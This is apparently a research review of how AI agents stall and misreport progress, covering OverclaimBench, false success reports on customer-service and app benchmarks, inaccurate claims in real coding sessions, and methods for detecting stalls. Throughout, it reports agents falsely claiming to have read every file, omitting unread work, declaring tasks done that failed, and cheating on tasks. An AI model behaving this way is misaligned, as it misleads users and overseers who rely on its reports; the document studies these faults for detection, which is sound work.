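The same model made no such errors on a second task, where success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, and half of the changes kept on the basis of those claims added nothing. A separate reviewer can therefore solve the problem only when it can see the facts that success depends on.

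Checking against the simulator did not make the agent better at choosing changes. Under all three arrangements, 56% of its changes failed to help, even when it received the latest count after each cycle. The check worked because it discarded the failures. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, not the numbers, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

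These results come from a small pilot with one agent model and a simulator that used only four features of the site. The agent's claims were also predictions about changes it had just made, not reports of measured results. The claims were uniformly optimistic, which is a reason not to use them as progress reports, but this doesn't show that the agent would have misreported evidence available to it. An outside measure can also miss problems. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted the extra sign-ups as progress, while the stronger model flagged them as unverified.

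Park and Choi describe an agent that was deployed on a consumer website for six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while measures such as visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent recognised the stagnation but carried on, because analysing the stagnation also counted as new analysis. This is a single anonymised case, but it shows that recognising a stall is not enough to make an agent change course if its rules still reward more of the same work.

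### Do people reveal their failures more clearly?

People solving a problem aloud may hesitate, contradict themselves or say that they don't know what to do. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 open models on the same 30 problems. These included word problems, diagnoses and open-ended case studies. GPT-4.1 scored each transcript for 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the averages for length.

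| Feature | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.7 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 0.5 |
| Evaluating the approach | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Verifying a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages for all model traces.

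People's reasoning became much less coherent when they failed, but the models' failed traces were almost as coherent as their successful ones. A reader who judges reasoning by its coherence would therefore find a person's failure easier to spot than a model's.

Self-awareness here means assessing one's own knowledge or abilities, or whether the task can be solved. It includes statements of confidence as well as difficulty, so the scores don't measure how often people or models said they were struggling. Overall, people scored only slightly higher than models, 0.86 to 0.80. The gap was wider in failed attempts, where people's scores rose a little and models' scores fell.

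The failed model traces also contained much less evaluation, verification and backtracking than the successful ones. This might mean models often fail without noticing that anything needs checking. But the averages combine all 30 problems, and a word problem offers more to verify than an open-ended case study. If the models failed more often on the case studies, some of the difference would come from the type of problem.

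The comparison between people and models also has limits. Speech leaves out steps that people perform automatically, and software transcribed the recordings. Both could make human reasoning look less coherent than it was. The models were also older open ones, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's trace on the unprovable inequality did include statements that it was stuck, but a monitor that read only the confident end would have missed all of them.

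## Do agents' reports of finished work match their logs?

People who hand a long task to an agent often read only its final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked whether these reports are accurate. In their test, OverclaimBench, they gave agents collections of files to review, then compared what each agent said it had read with the log of what it had opened.

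### Which files did the agents open?

The test has five tasks, each containing defects that the team planted.

| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a cloud system | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
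| Plan two weeks' work from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The agent had to write a one-page brief and state the scope of its review. The tools all worked and no files were missing. The files also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The largest collection, the proofs, filled 76% of the smallest window among the eight proprietary models.

Those eight models ran in their makers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if a tool had shown at least one line unique to that file to the agent or to one of its subagents, which are other agents that do part of the work for it.

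In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these incomplete reviews using the agent's final message, its saved report and the program's list of untouched files. It found that the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 409 reviews, didn't mention the untouched files in 213 and admitted to them in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs.

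In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra misled more subtly, by omission. It correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 told the user in one run that the main gap in its review was the 113 proofs it had not read.

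| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of these: false claim of full reading | Of these: gap left out | Of these: misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
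| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

The ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6's reports contained by far the fewest explicit false claims, but they usually omitted any mention of the files it had skipped.

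### How much do the figures depend on the test's design?

OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs, but it had seen only 57% of the text. OverclaimBench counts that review as complete because the agent had opened every file, so a stricter rule would result in more claims being counted as false.

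Omissions are more open to dispute because a good one-page brief doesn't always require reading every file, and an agent may reasonably search for likely problems instead. Not mentioning unread files is still a fault, since the agents were asked to describe their scope. If only explicit false claims are counted, the figure is 52.8% of incomplete reviews instead of 80.4%.

A single model judged all the reports, including those from other Claude models. It judged each incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the total counted as misleading. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because if the judge tended to read vague wording as a claim of full coverage, it could make the same mistake all eight times.

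The choice of tasks limits the results more. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The 67.9% rate therefore applies only to long, tedious reviews.

### What did the unread files cost?

Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents whose reports didn't mention that their reading was incomplete missed 42.0%.

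Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of their reviews covered the proofs, where defects were hardest to spot. Honest reporting did not make a review more thorough, but the user could see from it that more checking was needed.

Most of the missed defects involved lines the agents had not read. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the others. When agents missed a defect they had read, they sometimes described the text they expected instead of the text in the file. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof to approve. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and certified the proof. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

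### Does delegating the reading help?

Delegation could make a full reading easier, because subagents can divide the files among themselves. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs, half of which required subagents and half of which prohibited them. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for each model.

| Outcome | Subagents prohibited (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
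|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Left the gap out | 69 | 85 |
| Falsely claimed a full reading | 207 | 98 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the total number of misleading reviews matters more to a user, and it fell from 276 to 183. The share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

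The rise in the misleading share is hard to interpret because the incomplete reviews in the two groups are not alike. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the agents that would have admitted a gap may no longer have had one. Omissions rose only slightly, from 69 to 85, but the increase suggests that some agents pass on their subagents' work without checking what it covered.

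### False reports outside OverclaimBench

Other researchers have compared agents' reports with the result of the task instead of the log. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used to test stage tags. A false success is a conversation in which the agent says in its closing message that it has completed an action, such as a refund, but the database shows that it has not.

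The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. They falsely reported success in 616 of these (36%) and honestly reported failure in 753, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its traces often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Because most tasks succeeded, false reports of success occurred in 6.2% of all conversations.

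Advani also examined AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments and record "success" or "fail" in a database at the end. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". The figure excludes two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

A second model that reads the conversation is a poor safeguard against false reports of success. Advani tested whether five models could distinguish false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. Given one of each, even the best judge would rate the false success as more suspicious only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when the closing message was confident. The judge in OverclaimBench has an easier task because a program first identifies which files the agent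 left untouched.

False reports also occur in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.6% involved an inaccurate report, such as a claim that a test or deployment had succeeded when it had not. That is about 3,640 episodes, in at most 18% of the sessions. The true number could be higher, because the method misses false reports that the developer didn't notice or mention.

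According to Tang and colleagues, inaccurate reports make up a growing share of these episodes. But episodes became less frequent overall, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more inaccurate reports. The increase in share isn't statistically significant within either of the two groups of tools they studied, code editors and command-line agents. Inaccurate reports make up a larger share of episodes with command-line agents, whose use grew over the period, so that growth could account for part of the rise.

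Developers have started to measure the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic. They also cite a May 2026 report by the AI evaluation organisation METR that describes agents fabricating or misrepresenting their accomplishments.

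A report can mislead even when each statement in it is true. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two agents that had six days to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents' own reviews of their drafts had never recommended acceptance. In their final reports, however, the agents cited the most lenient of the outside review tools they had used, which had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

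### Why do agents overclaim?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards work that looks finished. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to a report that appears complete and a smaller reward, a, to one that admits a gap. If it catches a false claim with probability v and then gives 0, a false claim earns 1 − v on average. Training favours the false claim whenever

1 − v > a

If an honest admission scores 0.5, it has a higher expected score than a false claim only when the grader catches more than half of the false claims. Comparing each report with the log would help the grader catch more of them, while a grader that reads only the report has little chance of catching any.

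Undetected shortcuts can greatly increase a model's measured performance. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. These estimates concern cheating on tasks, not false reports, but a grader that missed either would reward it.

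According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made similar false claims about its own actions because graders in training rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not tedious ones, and there is no version of these models without that training for comparison.

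However, models may make false claims even if the grader never rewarded any. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would have had no false reports to penalize. OverclaimBench can't distinguish this explanation from a grader that rewarded false claims, because it tests models only after training.

An agent could also lose track of what it has done. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several devices, found that some required steps never entered the agent's plan or dropped out of it during a long run. But in 41% to 58% of the false declarations of completion, depending on the agent, the required file or setting existed but its contents were wrong. Agents often checked only that it existed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents' reasoning overlooked their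 own mistakes in 76% of cases, so the agents could not report them.

Losing track of what they have read doesn't explain agents' most extreme overclaims, such as the report on 240 proofs by an agent that had opened only one. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have read everything about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If losing track were the cause, false claims should be more common among agents that had read nearly everything, since a few skipped files are easy to forget.

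Advani found similar evidence in AppWorld, where agents falsely reported success in 88% of failed runs on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, these runs averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for other failed runs, so long work did not cause the false reports there. On the hardest tasks, they averaged 51 calls, compared with 34, which gave agents more opportunity to lose track.

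Some false claims may also come from subagents, if the main agent passes on their reports without checking them. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But agents that were not allowed to use subagents still made 207 explicit false claims in 600 runs, so relayed claims can't be the main cause.

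The evidence therefore counts against two general explanations for false reports, that agents lose track of their work and that they relay claims made elsewhere. The explanation that training causes false reports rests mostly on plausibility and OpenAI's account of o3. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), some agents acting in simulated physical environments reported success without having made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or treated a success report as the default way to end an episode. Their behaviour looks the same in both cases, which makes the cause hard to identify.

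None of these explanations requires an intention to deceive. OverclaimBench classifies a report by comparing it with the log, and a claim to have read 239 proofs the agent never opened is false regardless of why the agent made it.

### Why can the same agents understate their progress?

Wang and colleagues found the opposite error, in which agents tagged tasks as less advanced than they were. Claude Opus 5 made both errors, so differences between models can't explain the contrast. In Wang and colleagues' telecom tests, it recognised at most 64% of completed tasks as complete, and every wrong tag it gave to completed tasks named an earlier stage. In OverclaimBench, it falsely claimed to have read everything in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

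The results differ partly because the studies checked reports at different stages of the work. A report can overstate completion only when the work is unfinished, and understate it only when the work is finished. Advani looked for false success only among failures, and Smyth and colleagues calculated their misleading rate only from incomplete reviews, so neither could have found understatement. In their checks after completion, Wang and colleagues could have found no other kind of error.

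In the robot-control tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents ended each attempt by claiming success or failure, and an independent program checked the claim. Across three sets of 75 attempts, agents claimed success after 120 of the 126 successful attempts and failure after two. They reported failure after only 40 of the 99 failed attempts. When agents had to give a simple verdict, their errors were therefore mostly overclaims.

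Agents that must decide for themselves when to report can finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead.

Mid-task reports can be wrong in either direction, and there the form of the report matters.

| Study | Form of report | Standard of truth |
|---|---|---|
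| Wang and colleagues | One of four stage tags on every message | State of the simulated phone or account |
| Advani, τ²-bench | Closing message to the customer | Final state of the database |
| *CodeActionBench* | Success or failure, at the end | Independent check of the result |
| Smyth and colleagues | Written account of what the review covered | Log of which files the agent opened |

The definitions of the stage tags overlap, so a tag scored as wrong can still be a reasonable choice. The statement "I read all 221 modules" is not open to interpretation in this way, and the agent can check it against the record of opened files already in its context. The correct tag may depend on something the agent has no evidence of yet, such as whether a customer's phone works.

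The share of failures that Advani classed as false successes varied by setting, from 3% in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which Wang and colleagues also used, to 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail. Telecom customers can test their own phones and tell the agent whether a repair has worked, which may discourage false claims and encourage agents to wait before declaring a task complete. Advani cautions that this is only one such setting, with 15 false successes. The low telecom rate could also be partly due to the method, which searched messages for phrases, such as reports of a completed refund, that fit bookings and orders better than phone repairs.

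## How can an observer detect a stall?

A stalled trace may not contain any false claims, so checking an agent's report against its log can miss the stall. The observer has to work out whether the steps are still bringing the agent closer to completing the task. Methods range from comparing strings of text, which takes almost no effort, to writing a program that inspects one particular task. The methods that take more effort generally come closer to measuring progress itself.

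### Repeated text and repeated actions

Pipis and colleagues counted a loop when the same 30-gram appeared 20 times. This rule requires only the text and rarely gives false alarms, but it detects a loop only after many repetitions.

A more sensitive test compares each reasoning step with the one before it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., January 2026) applied this test to agents in a joint project of government AI institutes. Two open models, E and F, attempted 119 cybersecurity puzzles that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

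Seah and colleagues called reasoning stagnant if the Jaccard similarity between consecutive steps was above 75%. Jaccard similarity can be calculated as the number of distinct words two steps share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The rule flagged 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's.

An invented example shows how the measure can mislead. An agent writes, "Next I test whether key 17 opens the file", and might continue in one of two ways.

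| Next step | Similarity | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Next I test whether key 18 opens the file" | 8/10 = 0.80 | Testing a new key |
| "Perhaps the password is 17" | 2/12 = 0.17 | Returning to the same key |

A rule that flags repeated wording can flag a new test and miss a repeated one. A long, valid search often uses the same sentence for every case, so it can look more repetitive than a stall.

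Seah and colleagues also looked for attempts in which the agent made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row. This happened in 28.9% of Model E's attempts and 12.4% of Model F's. In their example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If it was moving across a map, each command could have taken it somewhere new, so identical actions are strong evidence of a stall only if they leave the task in the same state.

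Model E's much higher rates of repetition don't mean it was the weaker agent. In a comparison at a slightly higher temperature, it solved 67.5% of the easier set of puzzles, while Model F solved 56.5%. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts and Model E seldom did, so Model E's failed attempts had more time to become repetitive. For example, if a rule flags any attempt with at least one similar pair, and each pair has a 1% chance of being similar, it would flag 18% of attempts with 20 pairs and 73% of attempts with 130.

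The token limit provides another easy test. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens led to almost no more successes, so most of the extra work was unproductive. This test can reveal a problem across a batch of attempts, but not which ones stalled or when.

### Repeated meaning and varied stalls

An observer can catch paraphrases by using a model to convert each sentence or paragraph into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. Xie and colleagues used this approach to label "word salad". It would probably match the two sentences about key 17, which concern the same guess. But the sentences about keys 17 and 18 are also close in meaning, so an observer using this method could still mistake a systematic search for a stall.

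Grouping sentences by their activations, as Duan and colleagues did, may not distinguish a return to the same idea from renewed hesitation, because the groups that recurred before a loop consisted mostly of reflection and self-doubt. The grouping also used all the sentences in a finished trace, so it describes a stall in hindsight.

Neither kind of comparison can detect a stall in which the ideas differ. In NeuReasoner's example about pairs of integers, the wording and methods kept changing, but all 23 candidates remained.

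More variety can even accompany worse results. In the joint test, Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of distinct messages exchanged with its tools rose by about 142%, while the average score fell by about 39%. A detector that counted new actions as progress would have rated the worse runs higher.

### Labels from a model or a person

A reader can consider what a step contributes as well as whether it is new. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) presents 16 labels for traces from agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. The agent receives a set of alerts and must work out which component failed, how it failed and how the fault spread. The team developed the labels by reading 170 traces, then used GPT-5 to apply them to 3,073 traces from six open models.

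Three of these labels cover behaviour close to stalling. The labels in NeuReasoner, from Dong and colleagues, instead divide failures by scale.

| Source | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Repetition or failure to resume | The agent plans or reasons again without real progress |
| Riddell and colleagues | Excessive speculation | Long or circular speculation gets in the way of the analysis |
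| Riddell and colleagues | Failure to update belief | The agent keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts |
| Dong and colleagues | Within a step | A calculation or derivation is wrong |
| Dong and colleagues | Between steps | The model stagnates or switches back and forth |
| Dong and colleagues | Whole problem | The model thinks too long about an easy question |

Diagnoses were correct less than 55% as often in traces with the repetition label as in traces without it, a difference of at least 15 percentage points. A hard fault could cause both the repetition and the wrong diagnosis, so this doesn't show that stalling caused the errors. The traces also contained about five kinds of failure each, on average, which makes their effects hard to separate.

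Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels on 30 traces and reported an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is encouraging, but a sample of 30 may contain few examples of any one label. In addition, the repetition label applies to a whole trace, so it doesn't identify the step where progress stopped.

Seah and colleagues had a language model scan agents' transcripts for repeated actions, fixation on one approach and switching between approaches. The scan flagged all three much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, but they warn that it produced false alarms and missed some cases. A transcript's reader who can't solve the problem may not know whether a new approach is promising, so labels are likely to be least reliable on the problems where stalls are most common.

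### Signals from the model's activations

Activations can signal a stall while the model is still working. In NeuReasoner, Dong and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to find parts of the model whose activity changed during failures. During stagnation and switching, activity in these parts rose and fell in a regular cycle. Over a window of two, four or eight steps, the detector measures how much of the variation occurs at a single frequency and how evenly the rest is spread. When the detector finds a failure, the software inserts a special token that the model has learned to follow with a diagnosis and a correction.

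Removing the detector for failures between steps lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in two models on two sets of problems. Token use rose by 9% and 19% on Math500 but changed by only about 2% in either direction on GPQA. The detector therefore helps a little, but these figures don't measure how many stalls it catches. A systematic search that handles every case the same way might also produce a regular cycle.

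*UPAIR* makes a diagnosis only from two signals combined, because each is ambiguous by itself. A model may be uncertain because it is still exploring, and its activations may stop changing because it has finished.

| Uncertainty about the answer | Movement in activations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Continuing | Healthy |
| High | Stopped | Stagnant |
| Low | Stopped | Ready to answer |

To measure uncertainty, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the trace so far and assigns probabilities to a set of candidate answers. Uncertainty counts as high if it stays above its average over the first few steps, and as low if it stays below 5% of its maximum. For a question with four options, the low threshold requires one answer to have a probability of about 99%. Movement depends mainly on the angle between the model's average activations before and after a step.

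In tests with three reasoning models on mathematics, science and coding problems, *UPAIR* flagged stagnation in 64.3% of the traces that would otherwise have ended in a wrong answer and 5.4% of those that would have ended correctly. Of the flagged traces, 80.3% were wrong. On AIME 2025, where one of the models got half the problems wrong, 91.7% of the traces flagged by both uncertainty and movement were wrong, compared with 73.3% for uncertainty alone and 75.0% for movement alone.

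Like the futile rate in the Countdown study, these figures concern wrong answers, not stalls. The measure of movement may also partly reflect length. It averages activations over the whole text so far, so each new step changes the average less as the trace grows. In a trace of 100 equally long steps, the last step accounts for 1% of the average. If long traces are more often wrong, the detector could be predicting errors partly from trace length.

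The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. In a test that varied the size of the separate model, the same 1.5-billion-parameter version flagged 82.1% of wrong traces and 32.9% of correct ones. About a quarter of all the traces were wrong, so at these rates slightly less than half of the flagged traces would be wrong, instead of 80.3%.

When *UPAIR* detects stagnation, it changes the probabilities of words such as "wait" to encourage a new approach. When it detects readiness, it can end the response if the model has closed its reasoning and the leading answer is stable. In all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose, by 1.2 to 16.7 percentage points, and token use fell. Monitoring added less than 1% to generation time.

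*UPAIR*'s largest gain was with QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where correct answers rose from 15 to 20 out of 30 and no right answers became wrong. Applying the same change to word probabilities throughout every trace, without any diagnosis, lowered the count from 15 to 12 because it corrected two wrong answers but made five right ones wrong. This suggests that the timing of the intervention matters, although the comparison covers only 30 problems.

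### An early warning for loops

Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops before the text began to repeat. They first trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations inside a loop from those in normal reasoning, and it was right 99.8% of the time in the two models they studied closely. Predicting a loop is harder because the sentences before it still differ from one another.

For each new sentence i, the classifier gives a score, x_i, which is higher when the activations look more like those in a loop. The software then updates a running total:

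S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

The average score in traces without loops is r. A score above r raises the running total S, and a score below r lowers it, though never below zero. The software raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

In an invented example, r is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and S has to stay above it for three sentences.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Running total S | Above 2? |
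|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| 3 | 3.0 | +2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 3.3 | Yes: alarm |

The high score at sentence 1 has no lasting effect because the next score cancels it. The last two scores are lower than the first, but they still raise S because they are above average. The method can therefore detect a small change that persists.

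Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, using LoopBench and greedy decoding. Depending on the model, it gave a warning before 64% to 76% of loops, an average of 36 to 51 sentences ahead, and false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger an alarm, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but gave false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal traces.

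Some successful warnings may be luck. An alarm counts as successful if it comes at any time before a loop, so a false alarm early in a trace that later loops also counts. If such false alarms occur independently in 30% of looping traces, a detector with a 75% success rate recognises about 64% of loops.

The choice of r may contribute to the false alarms. Because r equals the average normal score, S does not tend to fall during normal reasoning. Chance variation can therefore push it over the threshold, and this is more likely in a longer trace. Setting r between the average scores for normal reasoning and for approaching loops would make S fall back more often, but the method would probably miss more loops or warn of them later.

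### What happens when loops are rare?

At least half the traces in a balanced test set like this one contain loops, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only 1% of 10,000 runs looped, a detector that catches 75% of loops and gives false alarms on 30% of normal runs would raise 75 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
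| Runs that loop | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 3,045 | 6,955 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 3,045 alarms are correct, or about 2.5%. If half the runs looped, about 71% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.8% for half its alarms to be correct when 1% of runs loop.

The same problem affects *UPAIR*. At its main detection rates, about 39% of the flagged traces would be wrong, instead of 80%, if only 5% of all traces ended in wrong answers.

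The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does after an alarm. A short reminder to consider another approach may do little harm to a normal run. Ending every flagged run would stop 75 loops but also interrupt 2,970 normal runs. The software could instead check the flagged runs again with a method that uses more computation. If that check confirms 90% of the loops and 5% of the false alarms, about 68 loops and 149 normal runs remain flagged. The share of correct alarms then rises from 2.5% to about 31%, assuming that the two methods make independent mistakes.

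### Estimating the chance of success

Rollouts come closer to measuring progress because they estimate the chance of success, P_t. They can expose a varied stall if few continuations recover from it. But they require an answer key and a lot of computation. Checking a 20,000-token trace at 20 evenly spaced points would mean generating about 10,000 tokens per rollout on average. Ten rollouts at each point would use about 2 million tokens, 100 times the length of the trace, and 128 rollouts at each point would use about 25.6 million.

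Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, use a cheaper measure. After each step, they calculate the probability, p, that a forced answer would be the known correct one. The contribution of step k is then

C_k = log p_k − log p_(k−1)

The share of steps with a positive C_k was higher in traces that ended correctly than in those that did not. Among the correct traces, it was higher in those whose reasoning GPT-5 rated as coherent. In one example, a step that introduced a formula for the sum of a cubic equation's roots scored +4.83, meaning it made the correct answer about 125 times as probable.

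Yoon and colleagues use the measure as a reward during training, when the answer is available. The measure, like a forced answer, can understate how promising an unfinished trace is.

The proof that the average C_k can't be negative applies only if the steps come from a model that already knows the answer. Under the proof's other assumptions, the average for the model's ordinary steps can't be positive. For example, if p is 0.4 and the model is equally likely to take a helpful step that raises it to 0.6 or an unhelpful one that lowers it to 0.2, the average p after the step is still 0.4.

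| | Change in log p | Chance without the answer | Chance with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful step | +0.41 | 50% | 75% |
| Unhelpful step | −0.69 | 50% | 25% |
| Average change | | −0.14 | +0.13 |

The ordinary model's average probability stays at 0.4, but the average logarithm falls because halving a probability changes its logarithm more than increasing it by half does. A detector that required C_k to be positive at every step would therefore flag normal exploration. P_t can also stay flat during a necessary calculation, so a flat stretch on either measure does not by itself establish a stall.

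### Checking the task itself

An outside check measures the state of the task, regardless of how the trace reads. Park and Choi's simulator did this by counting sign-ups. Such a check can distinguish the test of key 17 from the test of key 18, and it can detect a varied stall if none of the new attempts changes the task's state.

The main drawback is that someone has to build a check for each kind of task. In the cybersecurity puzzles, a program can easily check whether the agent has found the flag, but this doesn't measure partial progress. The result is the same for an agent that has spent an hour ruling out weak approaches and one that has spent it repeating a command, because neither has found the flag. A check can also miss useful preparation, such as planning a proof, that has not yet changed anything the check measures.

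Inspecting the task can also reveal that the agent's environment is at fault. Seah and colleagues used a keyword search and found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at the easier puzzles and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, all ten attempts by both models failed because the agent couldn't download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary web browser. In another, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py". Text measures might correctly identify repeated attempts in such cases, but they would not show that the environment needed fixing.

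The table lists the methods roughly in order of what they demand from the observer.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text or actions | The trace or action log | Loops and near-copies | Misses paraphrases; may flag a systematic search |
| Repeated meaning | A model that compares sentences | Old ideas in new words | Misses varied stalls; may flag similar but distinct cases |
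| Labels | A capable reader and clear definitions | Circular reasoning and switching without results | May misjudge hard problems or accept plausible errors |
| Early warning from activations | Access to activations and examples of loops | Many statement loops before the text repeats | Gives many false alarms, especially where loops are rare |
| Uncertainty and movement | Access to activations and a second model | Unsettled answers when activations stop changing | Misses confident errors; may be affected by trace length |
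| Rollouts | An answer key and many continuations | A low or falling chance of success | Can't distinguish necessary work from a stall when P_t is flat |
| Outside check | A program or person able to inspect the task | Activity that leaves the task unchanged | Misses preparation and anything it does not measure |

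## How far can a reader trust the visible reasoning?

Most ways of detecting a stall start from the trace's text, so they depend on how closely that text reflects the model's actual reasoning. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader uses the trace for.

| Use of the trace | The reader's question | Effect of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| An argument to check | Do these steps establish the conclusion? | None, if a complete argument remains after the reader deletes the stalled part |
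| A sign that the answer is right | How likely is the answer to be correct? | Repeated checks add little confidence |
| A report of progress | How close is the model to finishing? | The text suggests progress after progress has stopped |
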